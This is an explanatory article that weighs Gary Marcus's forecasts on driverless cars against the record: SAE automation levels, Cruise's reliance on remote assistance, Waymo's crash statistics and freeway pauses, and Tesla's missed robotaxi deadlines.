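# Gary Marcus on when driverless cars will arrive: his forecasts and the record

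## From the 2012 forecast to the doubts of 2016

Gary Marcus is an American cognitive scientist, an emeritus professor at New York University and a long-standing critic of the methods behind current artificial intelligence (AI). In December 2016 Uber bought his machine-learning company, Geometric Intelligence, and he launched Uber's new research lab, Uber AI Labs, as its director (Marinova, 2016, *Uber Just Bought a Startup You've Never Heard Of*). He left in March 2017.

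Marcus has written about the future of driverless cars since 2012. At first he expected them to become so much safer than human drivers that human driving might end. From 2016 on, he mostly argued that they would take far longer to arrive than the companies building them promised. Judging these predictions requires some agreement on what a driverless car is, because companies and critics have used the term for quite different machines.

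### Levels of automation

The usual definitions come from SAE International, an association of engineers, in its standard *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). It has six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5. At Levels 1 and 2 a human drives and must watch the road throughout, while the car helps with speed, steering or both. At Level 3 the car drives, but a person must be ready to take over when it signals. A Level 4 car doesn't need a person ready to take over. If something breaks or conditions get too hard, it reaches what SAE calls a minimal risk condition on its own, for instance by parking at the roadside.

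A Level 4 car is limited to its operating domain, meaning the roads, areas, weather and speeds its makers designed it for. The domain can be tiny. Airport shuttles on closed tracks have met the Level 4 definition for decades, so the label means little unless one knows where the car can drive.

A Level 5 car is not limited to a particular domain. It can drive anywhere in its region of the world, in any conditions that a typically skilled person could reasonably handle. It may still pull over and wait out a white-out snowstorm or a flooded road, since a person would have to do the same. No test can conclusively establish that a car has reached Level 5, or any other level. Under the standard, a level describes what the manufacturer designed the system to do.

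People outside the car can help it in two ways. In remote assistance, a person gives the car information or advice while the car keeps control. In an example from SAE International, a car stops for a large object in its lane. An assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag, and tells the car to proceed. In remote driving, a person steers and brakes the car over a data link, which SAE does not count as automation.

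### "Moral Machines"

Marcus made his 2012 forecast in "Moral Machines", an essay published in The New Yorker that November. The essay is mainly about whether engineers can build ethical judgement into machines, and driverless cars are its main example. Marcus wrote that automated vehicles would drive better and more safely than people "eventually (though not yet)". He expected that within two or three decades the difference would be so great that the law might no longer let people drive their own cars. Even if driving were still legal, he argued, it would be immoral, because a human driver would be much more likely than an automated one to hurt someone.

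Two to three decades from 2012 is 2032 to 2042, so the forecast is still open. Its legal half is hedged with "may" and could hardly turn out false. The underlying claim, that the gap in safety will be very large by then, can be proved wrong.

This was hardly optimistic about the near term, since Marcus named no date before 2032, and his "not yet" was right. In March 2012 Stanford CIS (2012), the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford's law school, published a rough calculation of how far Google's experimental cars would have to drive to show that they crashed less often than ordinary cars. It used the average crash rate of human drivers to work out how unlikely a long run without a crash would be for a car that was no better than they are. For 99 percent confidence, Google needed more than 725,000 representative miles without a crash. For fatal crashes, which are much rarer, it needed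 300 million. Google had apparently reached neither figure.

Four years later, Chris Urmson, who led the project's technical work, told a Senate committee that its cars had by then driven 1.4 million miles in autonomous mode with test drivers aboard (Urmson 2016, *Testimony of Dr. Chris Urmson*). He reported 17 minor crashes, most of which he blamed on other drivers. The mileage was less than half a percent of the distance in the fatal-crash calculation.

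In 2015 Marcus still counted "driving on extremely well-mapped roads" among the easier problems. *Machines Won't Be Thinking Anytime Soon* (Marcus, 2015), his reply to a question from the online magazine Edge about machines that think, gave it as an example of a problem that engineers could solve narrowly and were getting better and better at. He saw no appreciable progress on common sense or language. A car that drives itself only on roads its makers have mapped in detail is a Level 4 car with a small operating domain, so Marcus was in effect conceding that engineers were on their way to building one.

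### What the companies promised in 2016

By the following year the industry was promising much more. Ford (2016) announced on 16 August that it intended to have a "high-volume" Level 4 car in commercial operation in 2021, in a ride-hailing or ride-sharing service. Ford missed that deadline, and in October 2022 it stopped backing Argo AI, which was developing the technology for the car. Volkswagen, the other big investor, also withdrew, and Argo shut down, as Fortune (2022) reported. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said in a statement that Smart Cities Dive quoted that "profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale are a long way off".

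Some of that was about money, but Farley also called the broad deployment of Level 4 perhaps the toughest technical problem of our time. According to The Robot Report, he thought it still needed breakthroughs in cheap and reliable sensors, in software that runs on limited computing power, and in neural networks that can learn to drive more safely than a human in complicated cities. A large carmaker had missed its date on Level 4, which is a much easier target than Level 5, though one company's retreat does not establish that Marcus had the right reasons for doubt.

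Lyft's forecast went further than Ford's. Its co-founder John Zimmer wrote in *Lyft Co-Founder* that within five years "a fully autonomous fleet of cars" would provide most of the company's rides across the United States. Krisher (2016), in *Exec*, reported the prediction on 18 September 2016. Five years later, in September 2021, human drivers were still giving nearly all of Lyft's rides.

Google was more careful. In Austin in March 2016, Urmson said that the wait might be three years or thirty, depending on where one lived, according to The Next Web's *Great Techspectations* (2016). He expected driverless cars to come first to "places where the weather is good, where the roads are easy to drive" (Fox Business, *Everything We Learned About Google's Self-Driving Car at SXSW*), and to move on to harder places once the engineers had gained confidence. That forecast held up. Google's project,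 renamed Waymo, opened its first public robotaxi service with paying passengers and no human driver in the dry suburbs of Phoenix.

### The edge-case argument

In May 2016, seven months before the Uber deal, Marcus (2016) explained to Edge in *Is Big Data Taking Us Closer to the Deeper Questions* why cars that did well in California might be far from ready for everywhere else. His argument is about edge cases, rare road situations that a system's training data covers poorly or not at all.

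Marcus based his doubts on how a learning system gets its skill. Engineers train the system on a large set of examples, and it applies the regularities it finds in them to new situations. How well this works depends on how closely those situations resemble the examples. Engineers can test the system and see that it seems to work, but they have no proof that it will keep working somewhere different. So the cars were "terrific" in clear weather in Palo Alto, Marcus said, but had difficulty in snow or rain. Drivers in Palo Alto are also relaxed, and a system that had learned to deal with them might not cope with drivers in New York.

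Roads also produce many situations that are individually uncommon, so there is little data on each. Marcus cited a report that Google's great triumph of late 2015 had been to get its cars to recognise leaves. He said the systems "are just memorizing things", whereas people get by with little data because they can reason about what a strange object might be and how it got there. In his example, a person who has seen few parades sees the crowd and decides to stop and wait. Marcus said a car might manage this too, or it might be confused because the crowd did not match what it had stored about individual pedestrians.

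He added that a car has to be right almost every time, whereas nobody minds if a program recommends four books and the reader dislikes one. Weaknesses that hardly matter in a book recommender can therefore make a driverless car unusable.

The claim about memorising is the weakest step in Marcus's argument. A system that had only memorised would fail on every new street scene, and Google's cars had by then driven through more than a million miles of them. Learned skills do extend to new cases, and the dispute is over how far. The example of the leaves is also evidence both for and against Marcus, since Google's engineers did solve that problem. He had a commercial interest in the argument, though that is no reason to dismiss it. Bloomberg Law's *Uber Creates AI Lab, Buying Startup Geometric Intelligence* (2016) reports that his company was working on learning methods that need less data. If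 engineers can fix edge cases one at a time, the important questions are how many there are and how fast a fleet can work through them.

Some invented numbers illustrate the difficulty. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of odd event, each of which happens once per billion miles on average, and a company has gathered 100 million miles of data. The expected number of sightings of any one kind is 0.1, so the chance of no sighting is e^(−0.1), or about 0.90, and around 900 of the 1,000 kinds are missing from the data. But across all 1,000 kinds, an odd event happens once every million miles on average. A fleet that drives 2 million miles a week therefore meets about two a week, and about 1.8 of those are of a kind missing from the data.

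More driving helps, but slowly. The company would need 2.3 billion miles to have seen nine-tenths of the kinds of surprise, which would take this fleet another 21 years. A fleet ten times the size would take about two years, but would meet some eighteen surprises a week at the start.

A person who drives 13,000 miles a year, Urmson's figure for a typical American adult, would meet one of these events about once in 77 years, and so would have practice with almost none of them. If people cope anyway, they rely on something other than experience with that kind of event, which is what Marcus meant by common sense. The example is too harsh in assuming that nothing a system learns about one kind of event carries over to another. A car that has learned to give way to a marching band will probably do all right with a funeral procession.

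### Coping without understanding

The main reply to Marcus is that a car can get through a rare event without understanding it. The car has to detect that something is wrong and respond safely, such as by slowing down, stopping, or calling a person for advice. Its makers can also keep it away from places where trouble is common. At the parade, for example, a car that stopped merely because unidentified objects filled the road would do what Marcus's sensible human does, and a remote assistant could then suggest another street.

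Google's engineers were already working along these lines. In the talk that Fox Business covered, Urmson explained that they had programmed the cars to avoid pedestrians and cyclists above all, then moving vehicles, then static objects. A car with that rule can steer around a static object without identifying it. The engineers also had a partial remedy for scarce data. Urmson told the senators that after each crash they replayed the event in a simulator with hundreds of variations in the speed and position of the other vehicles. This gives them many test cases from one event, although someone must first have encountered or imagined it.

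Whether the imaginary fleet would be safe enough depends on how often an unfamiliar event leads to a death. Traffic accidents killed about 38,000 Americans in 2015, by the official estimate that Urmson cited, over roughly three trillion miles of driving, or about one death per 80 million miles. In the same distance the fleet would meet about 72 unfamiliar kinds of events. If it caused no other deaths, it would do as well as human drivers as long as no more than one in 72 of those events killed somebody, even if the cars quite often failed to interpret the events correctly.

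This reply has weaknesses. A car can stop only for trouble it detects, and learning systems can be badly wrong without signaling any uncertainty. Marcus described a captioning program that mistook a street sign with stickers on it for a refrigerator with food in it. Stopping is also dangerous in the fast lane of a freeway or on a level crossing. A car that calls for advice relies on a human's common sense, so anyone who makes this reply accepts Marcus's premise that the car has none of its own. They dispute only that driverless service has to wait until it does.

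Some sceptics accepted this at the time. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who later founded a company with Marcus, wrote around the start of 2017 that reasonable Level 4 systems would be technically possible in the not too distant future. He expected social friction with pedestrians and other drivers to confine the systems to restricted areas. He also quoted Gill Pratt, the head of Toyota's research institute, who had just said that nobody in the car or computer industries was close to true Level 5.

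The reply is much weaker at Level 5, where the operating domain is not limited and makers cannot leave out snow or New York. The car may stop and wait only where an ordinary driver would also be stuck. It can pause for a parade, but if it gives up at every unfamiliar set of roadworks, it is not driving wherever a person could. Remote assistance is a less clear case. SAE's wording does not plainly rule it out, because the car still does the driving while it takes advice, but a car that regularly needed advice where a typical driver would carry on would hardly fit the definition. The edge-case argument therefore applies to Level 5 much as Marcus made it, while at Level 4 it bears on how large the domain can be and how much human help the service will need.

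### Whether the two positions conflict

Marcus's 2012 and 2016 statements are compatible on dates. In 2016 he told Edge that all of these problems "can be solved eventually", and that they might be ten-year problems or fifty-year problems. That gives a range of 2026 to 2066, which includes the whole window he gave in 2012.

Marcus had not changed his mind about method either. In the same week as "Moral Machines", The New Yorker published another of his essays, on deep learning, the technique of training many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. In *Is “Deep Learning” a Revolution in Artificial Intelligence?*, the blogger pbokelly (2012) quoted Marcus calling the technique "only part of the larger challenge of building intelligent machines". Doubting that deep learning alone will be enough is consistent with believing that cars will eventually drive better than people. His months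 at Uber do not seem to have changed his view either. At a seminar in November 2017, he listed "safe, reliable driverless cars" among the things that still had a long way to go, according to MIT IDE's *Gary Marcus Probes AI’s Limitations* (2017).

Marcus became less confident, moving from an unqualified forecast of two or three decades to a range that reaches into the 2060s. He also set a higher standard. In 2012 he compared machines with human drivers, and a machine can do better than people on average while still occasionally failing in ways no person would. In 2016 he wanted cars to be "almost 100 percent correct", a standard that human drivers don't meet.

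The main tension between the two positions is over where and in what conditions the cars must be able to drive. A general ban on human driving would make no sense while automated cars worked only on mapped streets in mild weather, so Marcus's 2012 forecast requires something close to Level 5 by 2042. If his 2016 argument is right, larger machines and more data will not produce that on their own. Both positions can be right if someone finds a better method in time, but he gave no date for that.

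## The 2023 essays on remote human help, and Waymo's record since

In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission allowed Waymo and General Motors' Cruise to run robotaxis around the clock across San Francisco. About a week later, in *Face it, self-driving cars still haven’t earned their stripes*, Marcus called the decision a miscalculated bet by bureaucrats. He reprinted much of his 2016 argument about edge cases and wrote that nearly every word still applied, though he conceded that snow and rain had become less of a problem.

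He had two examples from the days after the vote. A Cruise car drove into wet concrete and got stuck, and ten other cars stalled in a busy street because, as he put it, they had lost contact with "mission control". The wet concrete was the sort of unfamiliar situation he had warned about in 2016. The stalled cars pointed to a different weakness, which was their dependence on remote human help.

Marcus concluded that "we don't actually have any truly self-driving cars yet". He wrote that every autonomous car on public roads had either a safety driver or someone watching remotely who could help. Waymo and Cruise were claiming only SAE Level 4, which allows remote advice. But SAE levels don't measure how often people have to help, and in August 2023 hardly anyone outside the companies knew how often they did.

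### What came out about Cruise

On 2 October 2023 a Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian after another vehicle hit her and threw her into the Cruise car's path. State regulators withdrew Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver aboard over the collision and how Cruise had disclosed it, according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Cruise Confirms Robotaxis Rely On Human Assistance Every Four To Five Miles*.

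A month later, The New York Times reported that Cruise's staff had been intervening every 2.5 to 5 miles and that the company employed 1.5 operations workers per vehicle. The next day, in *Could Cruise be the Theranos of AI?*, Marcus compared Cruise to the blood-testing firm whose founder was convicted of fraud. He wrote that he had known remote operators existed, but not that they were involved so often. He also cautioned that Cruise might be fussy and that many of the interventions might not matter.

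Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, replied that the cars were getting remote assistance 2 to 4 percent of the time. Teslarati reported that he objected to the newspaper counting every session a car started. Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles* recounts that a spokesperson then confirmed that a session typically occurred every four to five miles. Cars often requested help before it was certain that they needed it, for example when construction blocked their path. The spokesperson said that the assistants gave directions but did not steer, and that one was on duty for every 15 to 20 cars.

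That ratio of one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars is hard to reconcile with Marcus's reading of the Times report, in which each vehicle needed "1.5 external operators". Filling one post day and night takes about four full-time workers, so the ratio comes to roughly a quarter of a worker per car. Most of the 1.5 workers per car must therefore have been doing other jobs. Marcus was right about how often the cars got help, which Cruise largely confirmed, but he overstated how many people gave it.

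Cruise also wasn't planning to end remote human oversight. When an interviewer asked Vogt whether he could see a point at which it would end, he answered "Why?", according to Popular Science's *CEO of self-driving car company admits that humans may always be part*.

### Marcus's three categories and his forecasts

Marcus published a second essay in the first week of November 2023, within days of the Times report. *Rethinking “driverless cars”* replaced the usual division between self-driving and driver-assisted cars with three categories: self-driving (by which he meant Level 5), driver-assist and remotely assisted driving. He considered the third "basically just driver assist", with the assistant outside the car.

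The comparison with driver assist goes too far. With driver assist, the car may crash if the person at the wheel looks away. By Cruise's figures, its cars drove without help at least 96 percent of the time, and a car that could not reach an assistant was supposed to stop. Stopping can cause trouble, as the stalled cars had just shown, but it is a much less dangerous way to fail. Still, Marcus's third category identifies a real cost and dependence on remote help, which the word "driverless" hides.

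He made several forecasts in the essay, some of them conditional:

- If all the companies are leaning heavily on call centres, for instance hourly, then true self-driving is "a LONG way away".
- Uber and Lyft can stop worrying that machines will cut them out, and will need human drivers "for quite some time".
- The whole industry is likely to be viewed "in a few years as an epic fail", defeated by rare events and by AI that could not reason well enough.
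- Quite possibly nobody will make a profit from remote driving anytime soon. It is also unlikely to work as a permanent solution on public roads, because data links are too slow and too unreliable.
- Transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, will not get cars to Level 5.

He also dismissed Tesla's plan for owners to send their cars out as taxis, and he took the episode as a warning about general AI.

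Nearly all his evidence came from Cruise. Marcus acknowledged this, and wrote that Waymo was "probably better, but how much better is anybody's guess".

### Cruise closes and Waymo grows

Vogt resigned that November, as Fortune (2023) reported. Marcus had doubted that General Motors would continue with Cruise if things were as bad as they looked, and in December 2024 the company stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi programme.

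Waymo grew instead. In May 2023, by its own count, it was giving the public about 10,000 rides a week in Phoenix and San Francisco. By mid-2024 it was giving around 50,000 and had added Los Angeles. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (February 2026) reported over 400,000 rides a week and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, twice its size in May 2025. NetChoice, an industry group, later counted more than 500,000 paid rides a week in 11 American cities. The service was still giving more than half a million in November, according to Sataua's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

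The distance driven with no human driver rose just as steeply. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) put it at 127 million miles by September 2025, and Waymo (2026) put it at more than 220 million by March 2026. The cars drove about 50 million more miles between April and June 2026, roughly as many as in the four years from 2021 to 2024.

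### Whether the cars are safer

On a page titled "Waymo Safety Impact", Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The cars had driven 271.3 million miles there by the end of June 2026. They were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the human benchmark of 3.77. A crash counts if anyone was hurt, whoever was at fault. Waymo's cars were in about three crashes that seriously injured or killed somebody, 95 percent fewer than the 58 that human drivers would have had.

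Waymo's own researchers did this analysis. They took the company's crashes from federally required reports and compared them with human crashes that police had recorded in the same cities, excluding freeways. They raised the human injury rate because, by a federal estimate, about 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to police. They also gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, since some streets are more dangerous. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the human benchmark would fall to about 2.6, and the reduction to about 74 percent.

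The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, provides an outside check. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the official reports on 736 crashes of Level 4 vehicles from 2021 to 2024. They counted only crashes that they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police, to exclude minor scrapes that human drivers don't report. Waymo cars with no driver were involved in 64 such crashes over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same areas was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68 percent lower. Its rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower.

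The two studies agree closely on injuries overall, but their estimates of how often people crash differ. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. This is partly because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, and did not correct for unreported crashes. Waymo's injury crash rate was still 76 percent below their lower figure, so the conclusion holds with either benchmark. For crashes of all kinds, the reduction in San Francisco was only 35 percent, and in Austin Waymo's rate was slightly higher than that of human drivers, though the sample was small.

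Some of the advantage has little to do with driving skill. Nearly half of the 64 Waymo cars were empty when they crashed, so there were fewer people to hurt. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a car can beat that average without driving as well as a careful person. The researchers had to rely on Waymo for its mileage and could not calculate rates for its competitors, which do not publish their mileage. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so data from older miles may be a poor guide to how its current cars perform.

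Marcus had a more basic objection to such comparisons. In *Rethinking “driverless cars”* he wrote that nobody could assess the effect on public safety without data from cars that had received no remote help. That claim is too strong, because a pedestrian's risk depends on how the whole service performs, including its remote assistants, which both studies measured. No company has published the data Marcus wanted, which would show how well the cars drive on their own.

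### How much help Waymo's cars get

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies, including Waymo and Tesla, how often their remote staff had to help the cars. All seven refused to tell him, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. More than two years after Marcus's essay, Waymo had still published no rate of help per mile or per hour.

Waymo did disclose that about 70 assistants are on duty worldwide at any time and that roughly half of them work in the Philippines, as Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported. According to Waymo, the assistants don't monitor the cars continuously. A car sends them a question, and its software can accept or reject the answer. Only a response team in the United States could move a stopped vehicle, as The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US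 robotaxi operations* (2026) noted. The company's letter to Markey said that the cars resolve most of their requests themselves before a human responds, according to Particle News' *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for US Robotaxis, Says Humans Don’t Drive*.

These numbers limit how much help Waymo's cars could have received. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week. The cars were driving about four million miles a week, so there were at most 11 seconds of an assistant's time for each mile. If a car averages 15 miles an hour, a mile takes four minutes, so assistants could have been helping for at most a little over 4 percent of driving time.

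So Waymo's cars drive without help nearly all the time, and they don't each have a hidden driver. But the upper limit on the share of time they get help is about as high as the 2 to 4 percent that Cruise reported, though the real figure may be far lower. Nothing Waymo has published rules out help once an hour, which was Marcus's example of heavy reliance. If every car had asked for help that often, the staff could have spent more than two and a half minutes on each request.

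Peak demand matters as well as average demand, because a service with enough staff for an ordinary day can still fail when one event confuses many cars at once. In December 2025 a power failure put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions and held up traffic. Engineers had programmed the cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but the cars sometimes sent a request for an assistant to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo said afterwards that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that so many requests had arrived at once that some answers came late. To take invented numbers, 70 assistants who each need half a minute per answer would take about seven minutes to clear 1,000 requests.

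The assistants can also be wrong. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because cars had driven past stopped school buses. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, one car passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended after an assistant gave the car incorrect information, a case the National Transportation Safety Board later investigated. Waymo had assured the senator that its software could reject a bad suggestion, but it did not do so in this case.

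### The freeway pauses

Waymo began taking passengers on California's freeways in November 2025. In May 2026 it paused freeway rides nationwide after problems at construction zones, made corrections, and brought the rides back gradually from late July. On 5 November 2026 three of its cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident in San Francisco, a car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred it on 11 November, as Sataua reported. Waymo then paused freeway rides in all its markets. Waymo says that nobody was hurt in the recent incidents and that its cars hit nothing.

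This is some of the best evidence for Marcus's account of why the cars fail. Roadworks are common, but no two sites are laid out alike, and Waymo's engineers had spent weeks on this problem before the cars repeated the mistake. Waymo can't cite the safety figures in its defence here, because both studies compared the cars with human drivers only on surface streets.

A Level 4 service can respond to such a failure by narrowing its operating domain, as Waymo did during the pauses when it removed freeways and kept giving rides on city streets.

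### How the forecasts have turned out

Marcus's forecast about true self-driving has held so far. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) states that Level 5 vehicles "do not yet exist". But he made the forecast conditional on heavy use of call centres, and nobody can tell whether that condition is met while the companies keep their rates of use secret. Reimer agrees that the cars rely on people. "It is not autonomous driving," he told Sataua, because there are many human components behind the scenes. Marcus's forecast for transformers is still open, since no method has produced a Level 5 car.

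The forecast about Uber and Lyft was half right. Both still need human drivers. Lyft alone reported about 250 million rides in the third quarter of 2025, or 19 million a week, nearly forty times Waymo's weekly total a year later. But the advice to stop worrying looks worse now. In San Francisco, where Waymo sells rides through its own app, the research firm YipitData estimated in 2025 that Waymo had overtaken Lyft within Waymo's service area. In Austin and Atlanta, passengers book Waymo's cars through Uber, so Uber stays in business there but its drivers have less work.

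Marcus's prediction of an epic failure was wrong about the industry as a whole, though it fitted Cruise and might have been right if he had limited it to that company. Three years on, Waymo carries about fifty times as many passengers as it did in 2023, with fewer injuries per mile than human drivers cause. Marcus wrongly assumed that a company had to solve the problem of rare events before it could run a large service. Waymo hasn't solved it, but has grown by choosing which roads its cars use and paying people to advise the cars remotely.

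It is harder to say whether that is profitable, because Alphabet, Waymo's parent company, has reported the service's results together with those of its other ventures. Marcus's forecast was in any case about remote driving, which Waymo does not use to run its cars. His doubts about slow and unreliable data links apply less to a car that needs only occasional advice.

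## Tesla's promised robotaxis

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had been telling investors for years that owners would be able to send their cars out to earn money as taxis. In one of his 2023 forecasts, Marcus wrote that this "is not happening this decade, maybe not even next".

### Musk's dates

Musk has been setting dates for self-driving Teslas for more than a decade, and the table below lists some of them from 2016 on. Dow (2026) wrote in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* that whenever investors asked when customers' cars would drive with nobody watching the road, the standard answer was the end of the following year. In October 2026 Tesla changed the answer to the middle of 2027. Kothari reported in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Tesla's robotaxi fleet had more than 1,300 vehicles by early December, a count from Robotaxi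 Tracker, which relies partly on crowd-sourced data.

| Date of promise | Promise | Due | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2016 | An owner in Los Angeles can summon a car from New York | About January 2018 | Missed |
| October 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York as a demonstration | End of 2017 | Missed |
| April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis on the road | 2020 | Missed; about 1,300 in December 2026 |
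| April 2025 | Millions of Teslas driving fully autonomously | Second half of 2026 | Out of reach; customers' cars still need an attentive driver |
| July 2025 | Robotaxi service for about half the US population | End of 2025 | Missed; Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area only, with an employee on every ride |
| October 2026 | Customers' cars drive unsupervised | Mid-2027 | Not yet due |

The deadline for the promised millions of cars is still a few weeks away, but 1,300 is less than a thousandth of two million. A million robotaxis, the number Musk promised for 2020, is now one of the targets in the pay package that Tesla's shareholders approved in November 2025.

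This record is a good reason to doubt Tesla's next date, but a weaker reason to doubt that its promised robotaxis will ever arrive, because the company now carries paying passengers in cars with no employee aboard.

### Why the forecast about owners' cars can be tested

Most of what Marcus wrote about cars in 2023 is hard to score. "A LONG way away" has no date, and people can disagree over whether an industry is an epic failure. His forecast about owners' cars is easier to check because it covers a specific use, privately owned cars carrying paying passengers while driving themselves, and has a specific date, the end of the 2020s.

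People could still disagree about what would prove the forecast wrong. In the same essay, Marcus used "self-driving" to mean Level 5. On that reading, an owner's car that worked as a taxi only in parts of Austin wouldn't count, and his forecast could hardly fail before 2030. The ordinary reading is fairer, because Marcus was answering Musk's plan, which requires only a car that can do a taxi's work somewhere without its owner. A single publicity ride would be weak evidence against the forecast, but a few hundred owners earning regular income this way would clearly refute it. An Uber driver who uses Tesla's driver assistance at work doesn't count, since that driver has to watch the road.

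### How Tesla's method differs from Waymo's

Waymo's cars combine cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and they check what they sense against detailed maps Waymo makes in advance. Waymo prepares an area, tests there, and then opens a driverless service.

Tesla uses cameras alone and no detailed maps. It started with a driver-assistance system rather than a driverless one, and sells it to ordinary customers as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. FSD is a Level 2 system, and Tesla plans to keep improving it until nobody has to supervise it. The robotaxis run a modified version of the same software.

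Tesla's supporters expect this method to spread much faster. Cameras are cheap, and a company using this method doesn't have to map a new city in detail before entering it. The millions of cars Tesla has sold with cameras can also supply recordings of the rare events that worried Marcus in 2016. If the software becomes good enough, Tesla could turn many of those cars into robotaxis with an update, while Waymo has to buy and equip every car it adds.

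Software can seem almost finished to the people supervising it and still be far from safe without them. Suppose FSD makes one dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles (an invented figure). An owner who drives 13,000 miles a year would have to correct it about once a year, and would reasonably think it superb. A million such cars with nobody watching would make about 3,600 dangerous mistakes a day. Improving driver assistance step by step therefore leaves the hardest part, making the car safe without supervision, until last. The car also has only cameras, so it has no other kind of sensor to fall back on in glare or fog.

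Tesla announced on 2 December 2026 that its cars had driven 10 million autonomous miles, less than 18 months after its service opened. Waymo took ten years to drive its first 10 million, Kothari notes, but its engineers started in 2009 with much weaker computers and neural networks, so the comparison is weak evidence about cameras and maps. Tesla didn't say whether its total included miles with safety monitors aboard. Its cars had driven nearly 2 million miles without monitors by the end of September. To reach 10 million on driverless miles alone, they would have needed to average about 890,000 a week after that, and their best week up to 18 October was 558,000.

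### From Austin to eight cities

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with 10 to 12 Model Y cars, each with a safety monitor in the front seat. It began removing the monitors on 22 January 2026, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a critical blog post based on federal crash reports. Tesla expanded the service to Dallas and Houston in April 2026.

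Driverless operation grew slowly at first, then faster. In July, six months after the first rides without monitors, Tesla reported 380,000 miles of such driving (Compton (2026), *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). As late as 20 August, Bonk (2026) reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* only that the Austin fleet appeared to be running without monitors. By 3 September the total had passed a million miles (James (2026), *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). That month Tesla began paid rides in Austin in the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, and it added Dallas in November.

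In the week ending 18 October, Tesla's cars drove 438,000 miles in Austin without monitors. Waymo had averaged 406,000 a week there in the spring, and Musk declared that the race "was never a real contest". Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, pointed out that Musk was comparing Tesla's best week with a Waymo average several months old. Across the country, Waymo had averaged 3.9 million miles a week, seven times Tesla's national record of 558,000. Tesla also still depended heavily on Austin, where its best week equalled nearly four-fifths of that record.

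By mid-November Tesla listed eight cities for its robotaxi service: Austin, Dallas, Houston, Fort Worth and San Antonio in Texas, and Miami, Orlando and Tampa in Florida. Potter reports in *Tesla Cybercab Orders Open At $29,990. Subscription Is Mandatory* that the service covers only parts of these cities. Both states put few restrictions on driverless cars. Tesla cannot yet offer paid driverless rides in California, where Waymo has one of its largest markets.

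A shortage of cars probably isn't holding Tesla back. Loynds (2026) reported in *Tesla Cybercabs Are Facing An Unexpected Limitation That's Slowing Down Production* that Tesla can build Cybercabs faster than its other models but hasn't taken production to full speed. By Tesla's own count, more than 1,000 were in Texas by early December. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *马斯克坦言无人驾驶出租车难题* (2026) that a shareholder asked Musk on 3 December why the service didn't cover more ground. He answered that Tesla had to expand carefully and make sure the cars could handle especially dangerous junctions and complicated railway crossings. This removes part of the advantage that supporters claim, because even if Tesla doesn't draw detailed maps, it still has to find and check the hard places in each city, much as a company that makes such maps does.

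### Owners' cars in December 2026

No owner's Tesla is yet working as a driverless taxi, and the cars customers already have are still at Level 2. In November Tesla invited selected customers to order a Cybercab for $29,990 plus $299 a month, but the car will drive only inside Tesla's service areas, and the purchase agreement prohibits commercial use (Pappas, 2026, *Musk Says Passengers Do 'Unspeakable Things' In Tesla Cybercabs*). Musk expected to sell "a few" in December (Levin, *Tesla Will Sell 'A Few' Cybercabs This Month, Elon Musk Says*). He also described a future network that owners could add their cars to or withdraw them from, like a mix of Uber and Airbnb, but *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026) notes that he gave no start date.

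One obstacle is freeing a car that gets stuck, because a Cybercab has no steering wheel for its owner to use. In Tesla's own fleet, an employee connects to the car remotely and drives it out, which Musk compared to driving a radio-controlled toy. He told shareholders that opening that function to everyone on the internet would be dangerous, and that Tesla was still writing software to let owners free their cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal safety regulator, is also examining Tesla's certification that a car without manual controls meets federal standards.

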